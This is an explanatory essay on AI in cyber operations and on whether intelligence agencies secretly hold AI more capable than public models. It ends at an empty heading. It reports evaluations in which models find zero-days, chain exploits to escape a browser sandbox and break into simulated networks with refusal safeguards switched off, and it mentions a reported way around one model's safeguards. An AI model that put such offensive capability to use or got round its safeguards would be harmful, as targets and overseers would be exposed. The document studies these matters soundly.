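# Cyberwarfare and secrecy in advanced military AI research

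## Cyber operations, the units that run them, and how AI work becomes secret

In a cyber operation, one party enters, spies on, disrupts or damages another party's computer systems, or defends its own systems against such actions. When states direct these operations at each other, it is usually called cyberwarfare, though much of it happens between countries that are formally at peace. Artificial intelligence now does a growing share of the work. The strongest public models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and break into simulated company networks without human help. Governments have reasons to want such abilities and to keep them secret, and people outside government disagree about how much is hidden and by whom.

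Secrecy matters more in cyber operations than with most weapons, because a way into a computer system often stops working once the owner learns of it and closes it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists transitory capabilities and the difficulty of direct observation among the characteristics of cyber conflict.

### One intrusion, from the flaw to the effect

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to get inside an electricity company. It starts by learning what software the company runs, and then looks for a flaw in that software. Software makers publish fixes, or patches, for the flaws they know about, and a company that is slow to install them stays exposed. More valuable to the intruder is a zero-day, a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. (Plenty of intrusions need neither, because a stolen password will do.)

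An intruder needs an exploit to take advantage of a flaw. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not intend. Intruders often need more than one exploit. A web browser, for example, runs the code of web pages inside a sandbox, which isolates that code from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes control inside the sandbox still has to break out of it.

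Current models can do both steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together to escape the sandbox and run commands on the host computer. In another test, where its task was to exploit publicly known flaws, the model came across two zero-days and used those as well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

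A zero-day exploit loses much of its value once the flaw is patched. In May 2026 Google described what it called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, which bypassed the two-factor login of a popular system administration tool and was meant for mass use. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), Google told the tool's maker, a patch followed, and mistakes in the gang's own code had probably spoiled the exploit anyway.

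The holder of a zero-day can also lose it without a leak, through rediscovery, when another party independently finds the same flaw. The holder may never find out. If many people run similar models over the same popular programs, rediscovery should become more common and stockpiles of secret flaws should lose value faster than they used to.

The intruder at the electricity company is now inside one machine, perhaps an office computer in the accounts department. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) divides the next stage into establishing a foothold (a stable presence in the network), obtaining credentials such as passwords, gaining higher privileges, and moving sideways to other systems. In this example, the intruder works from the accounts department towards the machines that control the power supply. This can take months, and the intruder must avoid detection throughout.

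Most of the evidence on how well AI handles this middle part comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In May 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both ranges were easier because the model started with access already gained and nobody was defending.

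The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results surprised the people who built the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and its median run took 15.4 hours and used $168, according to the journalist Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The news site Thesis9, in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), pointed to two further limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

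The missing security team is the limit that matters most for espionage, which depends on going unnoticed. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on short, separate tasks. The model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor. That figure deserves little weight on its own, because the set had only 22 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra has since come out. Still, evasion was the only skill on which Irregular recorded almost no progress between the two models, which differed sharply elsewhere.

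OpenAI and Irregular disagree somewhat about how far these abilities carry over to well-protected targets. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which under its rules means the model can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. The Zero Energy results favour OpenAI's reading, since that network followed many of the practices that defenders recommend, but it was unguarded, unlike a serious state target.

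Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* reported in July 2026 that the security firm Check Point had found AI in some form at every stage of real attacks over the previous year. A company executive said that this did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI in use for all 14 of the tactics in a standard catalogue of attacks. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, the holders of two thirds of the accounts used AI for preparation such as writing malicious software, and a smaller number used it to move around inside networks they had already breached.

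These records cover only people who were caught. Defense One adds that in most of Check Point's cases, AI's role was discovered through the attacker's mistakes or monitoring by the model's supplier. An agency running its own model on its own computers would have no supplier monitoring it.

### Espionage, sabotage and defence

The intruder in the electricity company can now commit espionage, by copying documents and reading mail while leaving everything running, or sabotage, by switching things off, corrupting data or damaging machinery. The best-known case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

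Nearly all the work that leads up to this choice is the same. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra built an exploit for a zero-day in a widely deployed database system that let an attacker both run commands on the server and access its data. So a victim who discovers an intruder usually cannot tell from the access alone whether the intruder came to read or to destroy, and an intruder who came to read can later decide to destroy.

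Defence means keeping intruders out, detecting them when they get in, and repairing the damage they do. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how AI could help harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Defence and attack both start with finding a flaw, and differ in whom the finder then tells. A model that finds flaws helps both developers who want to fix them and attackers who want to use them, as New Zealand's NCSC notes in its advice to organisations, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*.

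### State cyber units

A state cyber unit is a military or intelligence organisation that carries out cyber operations for a government. The two main ones in the United States are the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command. The NSA, the signals intelligence agency, collects foreign communications and other electronic information and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. Cyber Command, which is part of the military, defends military networks and carries out cyberattacks. The same general leads both organisations.

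That arrangement follows from the overlap between spying and sabotage. Access that the NSA has gained for eavesdropping may be what Cyber Command needs for an attack. The arrangement also gives one official a conflict of interest, because an attack tends to reveal the access it relied on, which ends the eavesdropping.

Other countries divide the work differently. Israel's Unit 8200 is part of military intelligence, China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian service, and North Korea runs much of its hacking through its Reconnaissance General Bureau. Dozens of smaller states have their own units, which vary widely in size and budget. In several countries, the same unit also responds to civilian computer emergencies.

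### How AI work leaves public view

A piece of AI work can become secret in four ways, and several can apply to the same model at once.

Classification is the form of secrecy that has the force of law. Classified information is a government secret that only people with a security clearance may see. Some military AI is secret because of the data used to train it. The US Army officer Sablak (2025) points out in *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead* that systems the US military trains on classified material must stay partly concealed. Classification can also cover knowledge about a model that anyone can buy. In 2026 the Trump administration gave the NSA, the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and other officials until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The public may be using a model while only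 cleared officials, and the people they choose to brief, know how it performed on the government's tests.

In a restricted release, a developer gives only chosen users access to a model or to some of its capabilities. OpenAI planned a general release for GPT-6 Astra but limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give more defenders access later. Anthropic had earlier restricted all of Claude Mythos Preview. The company, the chosen users and often a government tester can see what such a model does, while everyone else has to rely on their reports.

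Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. OpenAI's staff had GPT-6.2 Astra building exploits in the company's own tests before the public could use it. Outsiders see a model at this stage only by invitation. The AI Security Institute, for instance, tested Astra for four days in November 2026, shortly before the launch, according to Constantin. A developer can also update a model without renaming it. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both of the institute's earlier ranges was newer than the one the institute first tested, and the institute warned that such later versions can noticeably shift its estimates of what the best models can do.

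In withheld publication, the public knows that the work exists but does not see all of it. Irregular published its scores for GPT-6 Astra but left out the technical details of the zero-days the model had found, because some of the flaws might still be present in systems that people use. It is passing those details to the parties responsible for the affected products. This is the mildest of the four, because readers know that something is missing, whereas a classified programme may give outsiders no sign that it exists. The reason for withholding the details also weakens once a patch is out.

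### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, rival states each build up their military power in response to what they believe the other has. The usual example is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Sablak dates it from the first Soviet test in 1949 and treats it as the root of the present contest in cyberspace.

The security dilemma is one explanation of how states that only want to be safe can end up in such a race. One state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure. In cyberspace, a state may enter a rival's network only to get early warning of attacks, but to a rival that discovers it, the intrusion could equally be preparation for sabotage.

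### Three views of where the secrecy lies

On one view, intelligence agencies may hold AI for cyber operations that is ahead of anything the public has seen.

Another view is that companies have the best models and governments get their strongest AI by buying it from them.

The remaining view is that companies do build the best models, but more and more of the work around them is classified, so the public knows less and less about what the models can do and how governments use them.

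## The case that an intelligence agency could hold AI ahead of anything public

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks from new technology, made this case in 2018. He was mostly concerned with narrow AI, which does one kind of task well, rather than general AI, which could do most of what a person can. He argued that narrow AI alone could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other countries, and that this would most probably happen inside the secret service of a nuclear superpower. His leading candidates were the NSA and the Chinese government. He expected the advantage to last perhaps no more than a year because competition in AI was so fierce.

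In cyber operations, a country could profit from much less than that. It would only need an undisclosed lead, a capability ahead of the best publicly known one, whose holder keeps it secret. Scaled down in this way, Turchin's argument has five premises:

1. An agency can learn from everything that outside researchers publish, and need publish nothing in return.
2. It has money, data, computing power and skilled staff.
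3. It has work for narrow AI, such as sorting through intercepted messages, long before anyone builds general AI.
4. Agencies have held secret leads before, above all in cryptography.
5. A rival that learned of the lead would respond, so the agency has good reason to keep quiet.

Turchin concluded that a secret government organisation would always be ahead of public knowledge because it could learn without publishing, and so would know everything public plus whatever it had discovered itself.

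Turchin was more cautious in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a book chapter written with David Denkenberger. They place the main AI race among commercial firms and universities, and call the commercial sector the most innovative. They say that large clandestine military projects could exist, and that public knowledge of such projects lags by many years. In their account, militaries have rarely invested in fundamental research but have been quick to seize promising work and speed it up with money and people, as they did with nuclear, rocket and computer technology in the 1940s.

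### Learning without publishing

Agencies follow open research. Gilbert Herrera, then head of the NSA's Research Directorate, said in The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (2023) that the directorate needs to be the agency's "eyes and ears" on academia and industry, which is why it has unclassified facilities at places such as universities. The directorate also builds its own tools. NSA's *Research Overview* lists in-house work on machine learning and foundational research on human language technologies.

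Whether an agency can gain a lead by absorbing published research depends on how much is published. When Turchin was writing in 2018, the leading AI laboratories published most of their important methods, so it was reasonable to ignore what they withheld. The companies with the best models now keep much of what they know about training them secret. An agency that read every paper would still be behind those companies unless its own discoveries outweighed what they had withheld.

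An agency can also steal unpublished AI work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research in the United States as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. In a joint advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

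Theft and distillation are good ways for an agency to catch up with an AI company, but to get ahead, the agency has to add something the company lacks. A stolen model is only as good as the original, and it falls behind when the company finishes its next one. A distilled model is usually somewhat weaker than the model it learned from.

The most plausible thing an agency could add is secret data. It could take a company's model, or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), and train it further on intercepted traffic, records of its own past intrusions and its private collection of zero-days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but lets them customise models or develop their own where a commercial product is unsuitable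 for security or mission reasons. A model trained on secret data might beat every public one at breaking into a particular make of military router and be no better at anything else. That would still be an undisclosed lead, though far short of the one Turchin had in mind.

An agency would gain far more by seizing AI research, as Turchin and Denkenberger describe. They suggest that governments may take over civilian AI research once its military value becomes clear, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. AI's value in cyber operations is now clear enough, but the American government has so far chosen to negotiate. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the June executive order on testing frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation and forbids any mandatory licensing scheme. When Anthropic refused to relax some of its limits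 on military use, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Turchin thought China might find such a takeover easier, since political power there is more centralised.

### Money, people and data

Turchin wrote that the NSA had about 40,000 staff and a budget of around $10 billion, and believed that a nuclear superpower had almost unlimited money for a secret AI project compared with any company. That comparison is weaker now that several of the largest technology companies each spend many times $10 billion a year, much of it on data centres. The NSA's budget also has to cover all its eavesdropping and codebreaking as well as its AI. A superpower could still outspend any one company, but it would then have to hide a very large project.

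Herrera has spoken of a high cost of entry for building large language models, MeriTalk reported. Three years after his interview with The Record, Trump's memorandum called for a plan to give every national security agency adequate access to advanced computing, including new high-security facilities. This suggests that the agencies did not already have all the computing power they needed.

They also seem to be short of people. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster, and ordered the creation of a reserve of outside experts for the government to call on. By late 2025, the government had fired the NSA's chief AI officer, Vinh Nguyen. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, described him in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded late that year, as one of the best civil servants he had ever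 worked with.

An agency's clearest advantage is its data, which also explains its early interest in narrow AI. In *Interview with the Head of the NSA's Research Directorate*, the security technologist Schneier quotes *MIT Technology Review* on how the NSA collects so much data that finding everything of value is nearly impossible. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, says that it has used AI in various forms for decades. So Turchin was right that an agency would want narrow AI long before general AI existed. But this doesn't show that the NSA had the best AI, and since it was overwhelmed by its own data, its tools evidently did not meet its needs.

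Turchin also assumed that narrow AI would keep advancing while general AI lagged. In cyber operations, roughly the opposite happened. The models that now find zero-days and move through simulated corporate networks are general-purpose systems that companies built for paying customers. An agency that had put its best people on specialised tools might have been ahead in 2018 but behind a few years later.

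Herrera's remarks in 2023 fit that picture. He told The Record that AI was developing much faster than he had expected, and that he was only beginning to believe it could support scientific research. He had been involved in AI for some time and ran the largest research organisation in American intelligence. If his own staff had secretly built something as good as the chatbots of that spring, he would hardly have been surprised by them. He may have feigned surprise to protect a secret, but saying less would have protected it just as well.

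### Why cryptography is an awkward precedent

In an online discussion of Turchin's argument, someone who had worked in cryptography said that people in the field generally considered the NSA to be 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. The same person added that the agency's mathematicians mostly ignored academic work because it was behind, and that a few of them watched it only to learn which of their secrets had become public. If that is right, the NSA's lead in cryptography came from its own staff and almost not at all from open research. Although this lead is the best example of a secret one and seems to support Turchin, it would then not have arisen in the way he expected.

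Another participant asked whether the NSA was also 20 to 30 years ahead in AI, which should put it close to general AI, and if not, why it had missed the opportunity. The former cryptographer saw no reason to think it was ahead. The agency's main interest was signals intelligence, where the important ideas had come from number theory, linear algebra and a few other branches of mathematics. So it recruited talented pure mathematicians, whereas building AI takes engineers and programmers. The former cryptographer acknowledged that this might have changed in the previous five years.

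Another reason is that modern AI needed hardware. In cryptography, a mathematician can make a discovery with pencil and paper, so a small, gifted group can work far ahead of everyone else for a long time. Herrera counts three AI "winters", when hopes for AI ran into the limits of the technology, before the field succeeded. He credits that success to enough computing power, enough data and new chips such as GPUs. An agency could not have trained a 2026 model in 2006, however clever its staff, because nobody had made the chips.

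A more recent statement also casts doubt on the larger estimate. If the NSA had been 20 years ahead in AI in 2018, it would already have had what the public can expect to see in about 2038. But in August 2026 Kosiba told a conference near Washington that the agency wants access to "all the models" on the commercial market. An agency that had possessed 2038 technology for eight years would have little reason to seek current commercial products urgently. Kosiba's statement is compatible with a lead of a few months, since an agency might want every commercial model in order to build on them.

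### Knowing that one is ahead

Turchin argued that a state can rely on a lead in AI only if it knows it has one, and rivals can make this difficult. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union made vague claims that the secret of the bomb was no longer a secret, which left its real progress uncertain. Turchin concluded that a state would need very intrusive surveillance of its rivals before it could trust its own advantage. Intelligence agencies already do that kind of work and companies do not, so he thought an agency was the most likely to hold a lead it could use. He added that if neither side can tell who is ahead, both may hold back from attacking.

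Turchin's example is Enigma, the cipher machine that Germany used in the Second World War. The Allies broke it with the help of the bombe, an electromechanical device designed by Alan Turing that tested possible settings of the machine. Turchin counts the bombe as narrow AI, which stretches the term. He reasons that if the Germans had had similar codebreaking technology, they would have mentioned it in the messages that the Allies were reading, and they would have understood the danger and switched to harder codes. They did neither, so the Allies probably knew that they were ahead.

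The history of Enigma only partly supports Turchin's argument. The German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic U-boats in February 1942, which shut Allied codebreakers out for about ten months. Meanwhile, its own codebreakers were reading a British convoy cipher. Germany kept trusting Enigma even though it had skilled codebreakers, so an enemy's failure to abandon its codes is weaker evidence than Turchin supposes. But the British learned that their convoy cipher was insecure partly by reading German messages. This supports his broader claim, since access to the enemy's communications corrected a mistaken belief about who could read what.

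Rival AI programmes are harder to observe than most weapons. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, recalls in CISAC's *Spy vs. AI* that the United States developed the U-2 spy plane when its existing surveillance could no longer penetrate Soviet airspace, and that within a few years U-2s were photographing Soviet missile installations in Cuba. An AI model is a file, so a photograph of the data centre that holds it doesn't show how good it is. To find out, an agency would have to steal the model, read its developers' test results or catch it being used in an intrusion. Trump's memorandum makes collecting and analysing threatening foreign AI technologies a priority for American agencies. Neuberger draws a different lesson from the U-2, that intelligence agencies should make use of America's private sector.

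Turchin's point about knowledge also limits what anyone can infer from an agency's silence. An agency with a lead would keep quiet so that rivals did not respond, but one without a lead would also keep quiet because it gains from its rivals' uncertainty, much as the Soviet Union did in 1947.

### Searching for a programme designed to stay hidden

Turchin cites press reports of 137 AI projects at the CIA and of MonsterMind, a system that would automatically detect and neutralise foreign cyberattacks on the United States. But he says that searching open data for the most serious projects is useless because information about them will be secret.

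On this reasoning, a project that outsiders can see is not a serious one, and outsiders should expect to find no serious projects, so no search could count against the view. The same argument would support the claim that any agency in any country has a hidden lead.

The case also depends on a secret programme leaving no visible traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he inferred that other countries were working on a bomb. A large secret AI programme would need its researchers to stop publishing, and it would need suppliers for its chips and electricity. If outsiders look for these traces and find none, a large programme becomes less likely, and the harder the traces would be to hide, the less likely it becomes. A small programme, such as a dozen people adapting an existing model, would leave almost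 no traces.

*Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important* argues that outsiders tend to conclude that a whole intelligence agency is harmless because they can easily see its weak and corrupt parts but can hardly see its well-protected parts at all. Government Executive (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that security agencies are too slow to adopt frontier AI. Even if that is true of nearly everyone at the NSA, one protected team could be an exception.

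White House officials are not outsiders, since the president can ask to hear about any classified programme. In the White House memorandum, Trump gave agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use, which implies that the public had the better tools. The order concerns the workforce as a whole, so it cannot rule out a small group with something better, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex that might show otherwise. But if the order was meant as cover for a hidden lead, it caused a lot of disruption for that purpose, since it obliged every intelligence agency to rework its purchasing.

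Buchanan's account supports the same conclusion. He told ChinaTalk that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector, whereas the government paid for nuclear and space technology. He fears that America will invent AI but other countries will be the first to learn how to use it in war, as Germany did with the tank after Britain and France invented it. Buchanan has never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, and could have been unaware of a closely held programme. But he worked on President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, and it would be strange to write government policy around companies' models if the government had better ones.

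Any one of these officials might be misinformed or misleading, but it is harder to believe that Herrera, Kosiba, Buchanan and two administrations all acted as though the companies were ahead while an American agency secretly had a better general model. But nearly all of this evidence is American, and it reveals very little about China's Ministry of State Security.

Turchin's view is easier to test once someone specifies the size of the lead and the capability it covers. Events since 2018 rule out a 20-year lead in AI as a whole. But a six-month lead in breaking into one foreign army's routers would leave no trace in budgets, journals or presidential memoranda, and an agency could gain and lose it without anyone outside finding out.

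## The case that governments get their strongest AI from companies

Kosiba and Herrera talked about commercial AI as customers who needed it, and the simplest explanation is that they meant it. On this view, a state cyber unit may keep much of how it uses a company's model secret, but it has no better model of its own.

### Why companies would be ahead

Training a frontier model is expensive, but a company can recover the cost from millions of customers, who mostly want help with programming, writing and office work. Skill at hacking is largely a by-product of skill at programming. An agency that wanted an equally good model would have to pay for all that general ability to get the part it needed, and would have no customers to help cover the cost.

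In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for cyber defenders over six months, according to Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. That is five times the $200 million contract that the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating when they fell out, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The comparison is rough because OpenAI presumably counts the access at its own prices, the contract was with a single supplier, and neither sum is the cost of training a model. The American government also keeps much of its spending on classified AI secret, so outsiders cannot compare its total with the companies'. Still, Cyber Command got its first dedicated AI funding only in 2026.

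Even the companies are short of computing capacity. In the spring the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to about 70 more companies. Officials including the AI adviser David Sacks believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the government had run an equally good model in its own data centres, its officials would have had less reason to worry about Anthropic's capacity.

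Companies also replace their models every few months. OpenAI's model for cyber defenders in April was GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the company released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5 in June. An agency that started secretly building a model to match Mythos Preview in April would have had a newer model to match two months later.

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said on the record in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that the command was building infrastructure to let its operators switch between models regardless of who made them. He said they might even want "an open-source made-in-China model". An organisation builds such infrastructure if it expects the best model to keep changing and to keep coming from outside. But Novotny was speaking for Cyber Command, and a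 secret research group at the NSA would not necessarily have told him about its work. He also said, vaguely, that his operators were "very well set" for what they needed at the time.

### The NSA gets Mythos during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the contract talks, which soured in January 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to OpenAI. But according to domain-b's *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says*, OpenAI said the Defense Department had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services.

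In April Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and named only 12 of them. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing the use of Mythos across the federal government, and that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded the value of its work. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA was already using the model. One said others in the Defense Department were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

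CISA, the civilian cyber agency, did not have Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do, according to a second *Scoop* by Axios (2026), and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was reportedly already testing the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic left CISA out or the agency was slow to ask. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber staff in Washington. Axios's *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial ones. So for a few weeks in the spring, parts of the American government were applying to private companies for access to the strongest cyber tools anyone had publicly described.

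Officials told Bloomberg that the NSA was using at least some of its access to Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software and to compare the model with other tools it used (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). The model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency. The officials did not say what Mythos had found, or whether the NSA already knew about any of it.

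In May General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced a joint task force in an internal email. Politico learned of this from three people familiar with the effort, and The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises Politico's report. The task force is to work out how to run Silicon Valley companies' models safely on "high-side" systems, the most highly classified networks. The NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, and a Cyber Command officer leads the effort. The arrival of company models that find flaws faster than the best human hackers prompted the effort, according to this account.

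### Engineers inside the agency, and a test on classified systems

In early June, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware, which relayed the report, they were there to help the agency use Mythos and to customise it for "specialized applications". The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then still fighting Anthropic in court.

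On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to Rudd. An anonymous official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, carried in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the test together under Project Glasswing. The model had identified certain flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the Economist's defence editor also wrote that an official, possibly the same one, had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd.

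This was a red-team exercise, in which people with permission attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that nobody claims an outsider got in. Warner's public remark is good evidence that a test took place, but the more modest account of its results depends on anonymous officials.

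Even the modest account is some of the best evidence for the customer view. If the NSA had already had a better model for finding flaws, it would probably have used it on the classified systems it helps protect, and Mythos should have found little that was new. The NSA may have known about some of the flaws and been waiting for repairs, or it may have kept a secret tool for foreign targets and withheld it from its defence staff. But hiding a tool that way would have left the agency's own classified networks exposed, which is a serious drawback.

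### Two weeks without Mythos 5

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted model that the company had released widely that month. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and thought it did not justify the order.

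Two anonymous sources told Defense One that parts of the NSA were among those that lost access to Mythos 5, though one said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The official who corrected Warner also said that the agency's red teams had lost access, because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing.

By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Anthropic to restore trusted cyber defenders' access to Mythos 5 (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). GovCon Wire reports that the Commerce Department did not reveal how many organisations qualified or how it chose them. The remaining controls were gone by 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained them.

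The US government itself cut off the NSA, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a company could or would do so. It does suggest that some NSA staff were using Mythos 5 through a service Anthropic controlled, since a copy on the agency's own computers would probably have kept working.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government in a letter to lift the order. According to SecurityWeek, they described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits, but "not uniquely good". If they are right, a government that loses one supplier can turn to another, but it still depends on the industry.

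### August to November

A New York Times report of 16 August, citing current and former officials, added that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. According to *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of that report, the military said it had almost entirely replaced Claude for Government, Anthropic's ordinary product for agencies, with other companies' models. Mythos was harder to give up, and one former senior official compared doing so to unilateral disarmament. In July, the Air Force told its main contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but a month later it told them they could leave everything in place for now.

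Later in August, Kosiba said the NSA wants "all the models." This is the clearest official statement in this story, but it is vague. He would not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or getting a model for security tests of classified networks. It also reports that federal customers got GPT-5.6 in August, several weeks after its public release in July.

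On 17 November OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, counting both what the models read and what they wrote. Earlier that month, people at a NATO-linked exercise in Tallinn had used OpenAI's tools to build and run AI agents for cyber operations, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). OpenAI also supplies national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry that defends civilian infrastructure.

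The NATO arrangement is public and the head of NATO's agency has commented on it, so there is little doubt that it exists. It is weaker evidence about hidden leads than the Mythos reports, because NATO's agency runs and protects the alliance's networks and nobody suspected it of having a secret frontier model.

### Is the NSA attacking anyone with Mythos?

Accounts differ, partly because journalists have summarised each other's anonymous sources. In April Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos, but noted that most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems. Curry wrote in May that it was unclear whether any part of the administration had used the model offensively.

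The Financial Times then reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. But the FT's sources did not know whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with active operations, and they said only that they expected the model to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* left out those qualifications and said the agency was apparently using the model for offensive purposes.

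The August report also exists in two versions. According to Defense One, the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Antipov says the agency was looking for weak points in those countries' infrastructure. An agency can evaluate a model without touching a foreign computer, by testing it on a laboratory copy of the target's equipment. Looking for weak points in the actual infrastructure may involve live reconnaissance, though even that stops short of breaking in.

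Kosiba came closest to an official answer in an August speech. He said that AI agents were already at work "in the engagements we are in today", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race*. He did not name a model or say whether those engagements were attacks. The reports are fairly good evidence of preparation for offensive use, but none describes a particular intrusion that Mythos carried out for the NSA.

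### Would an agency with a better model do all this?

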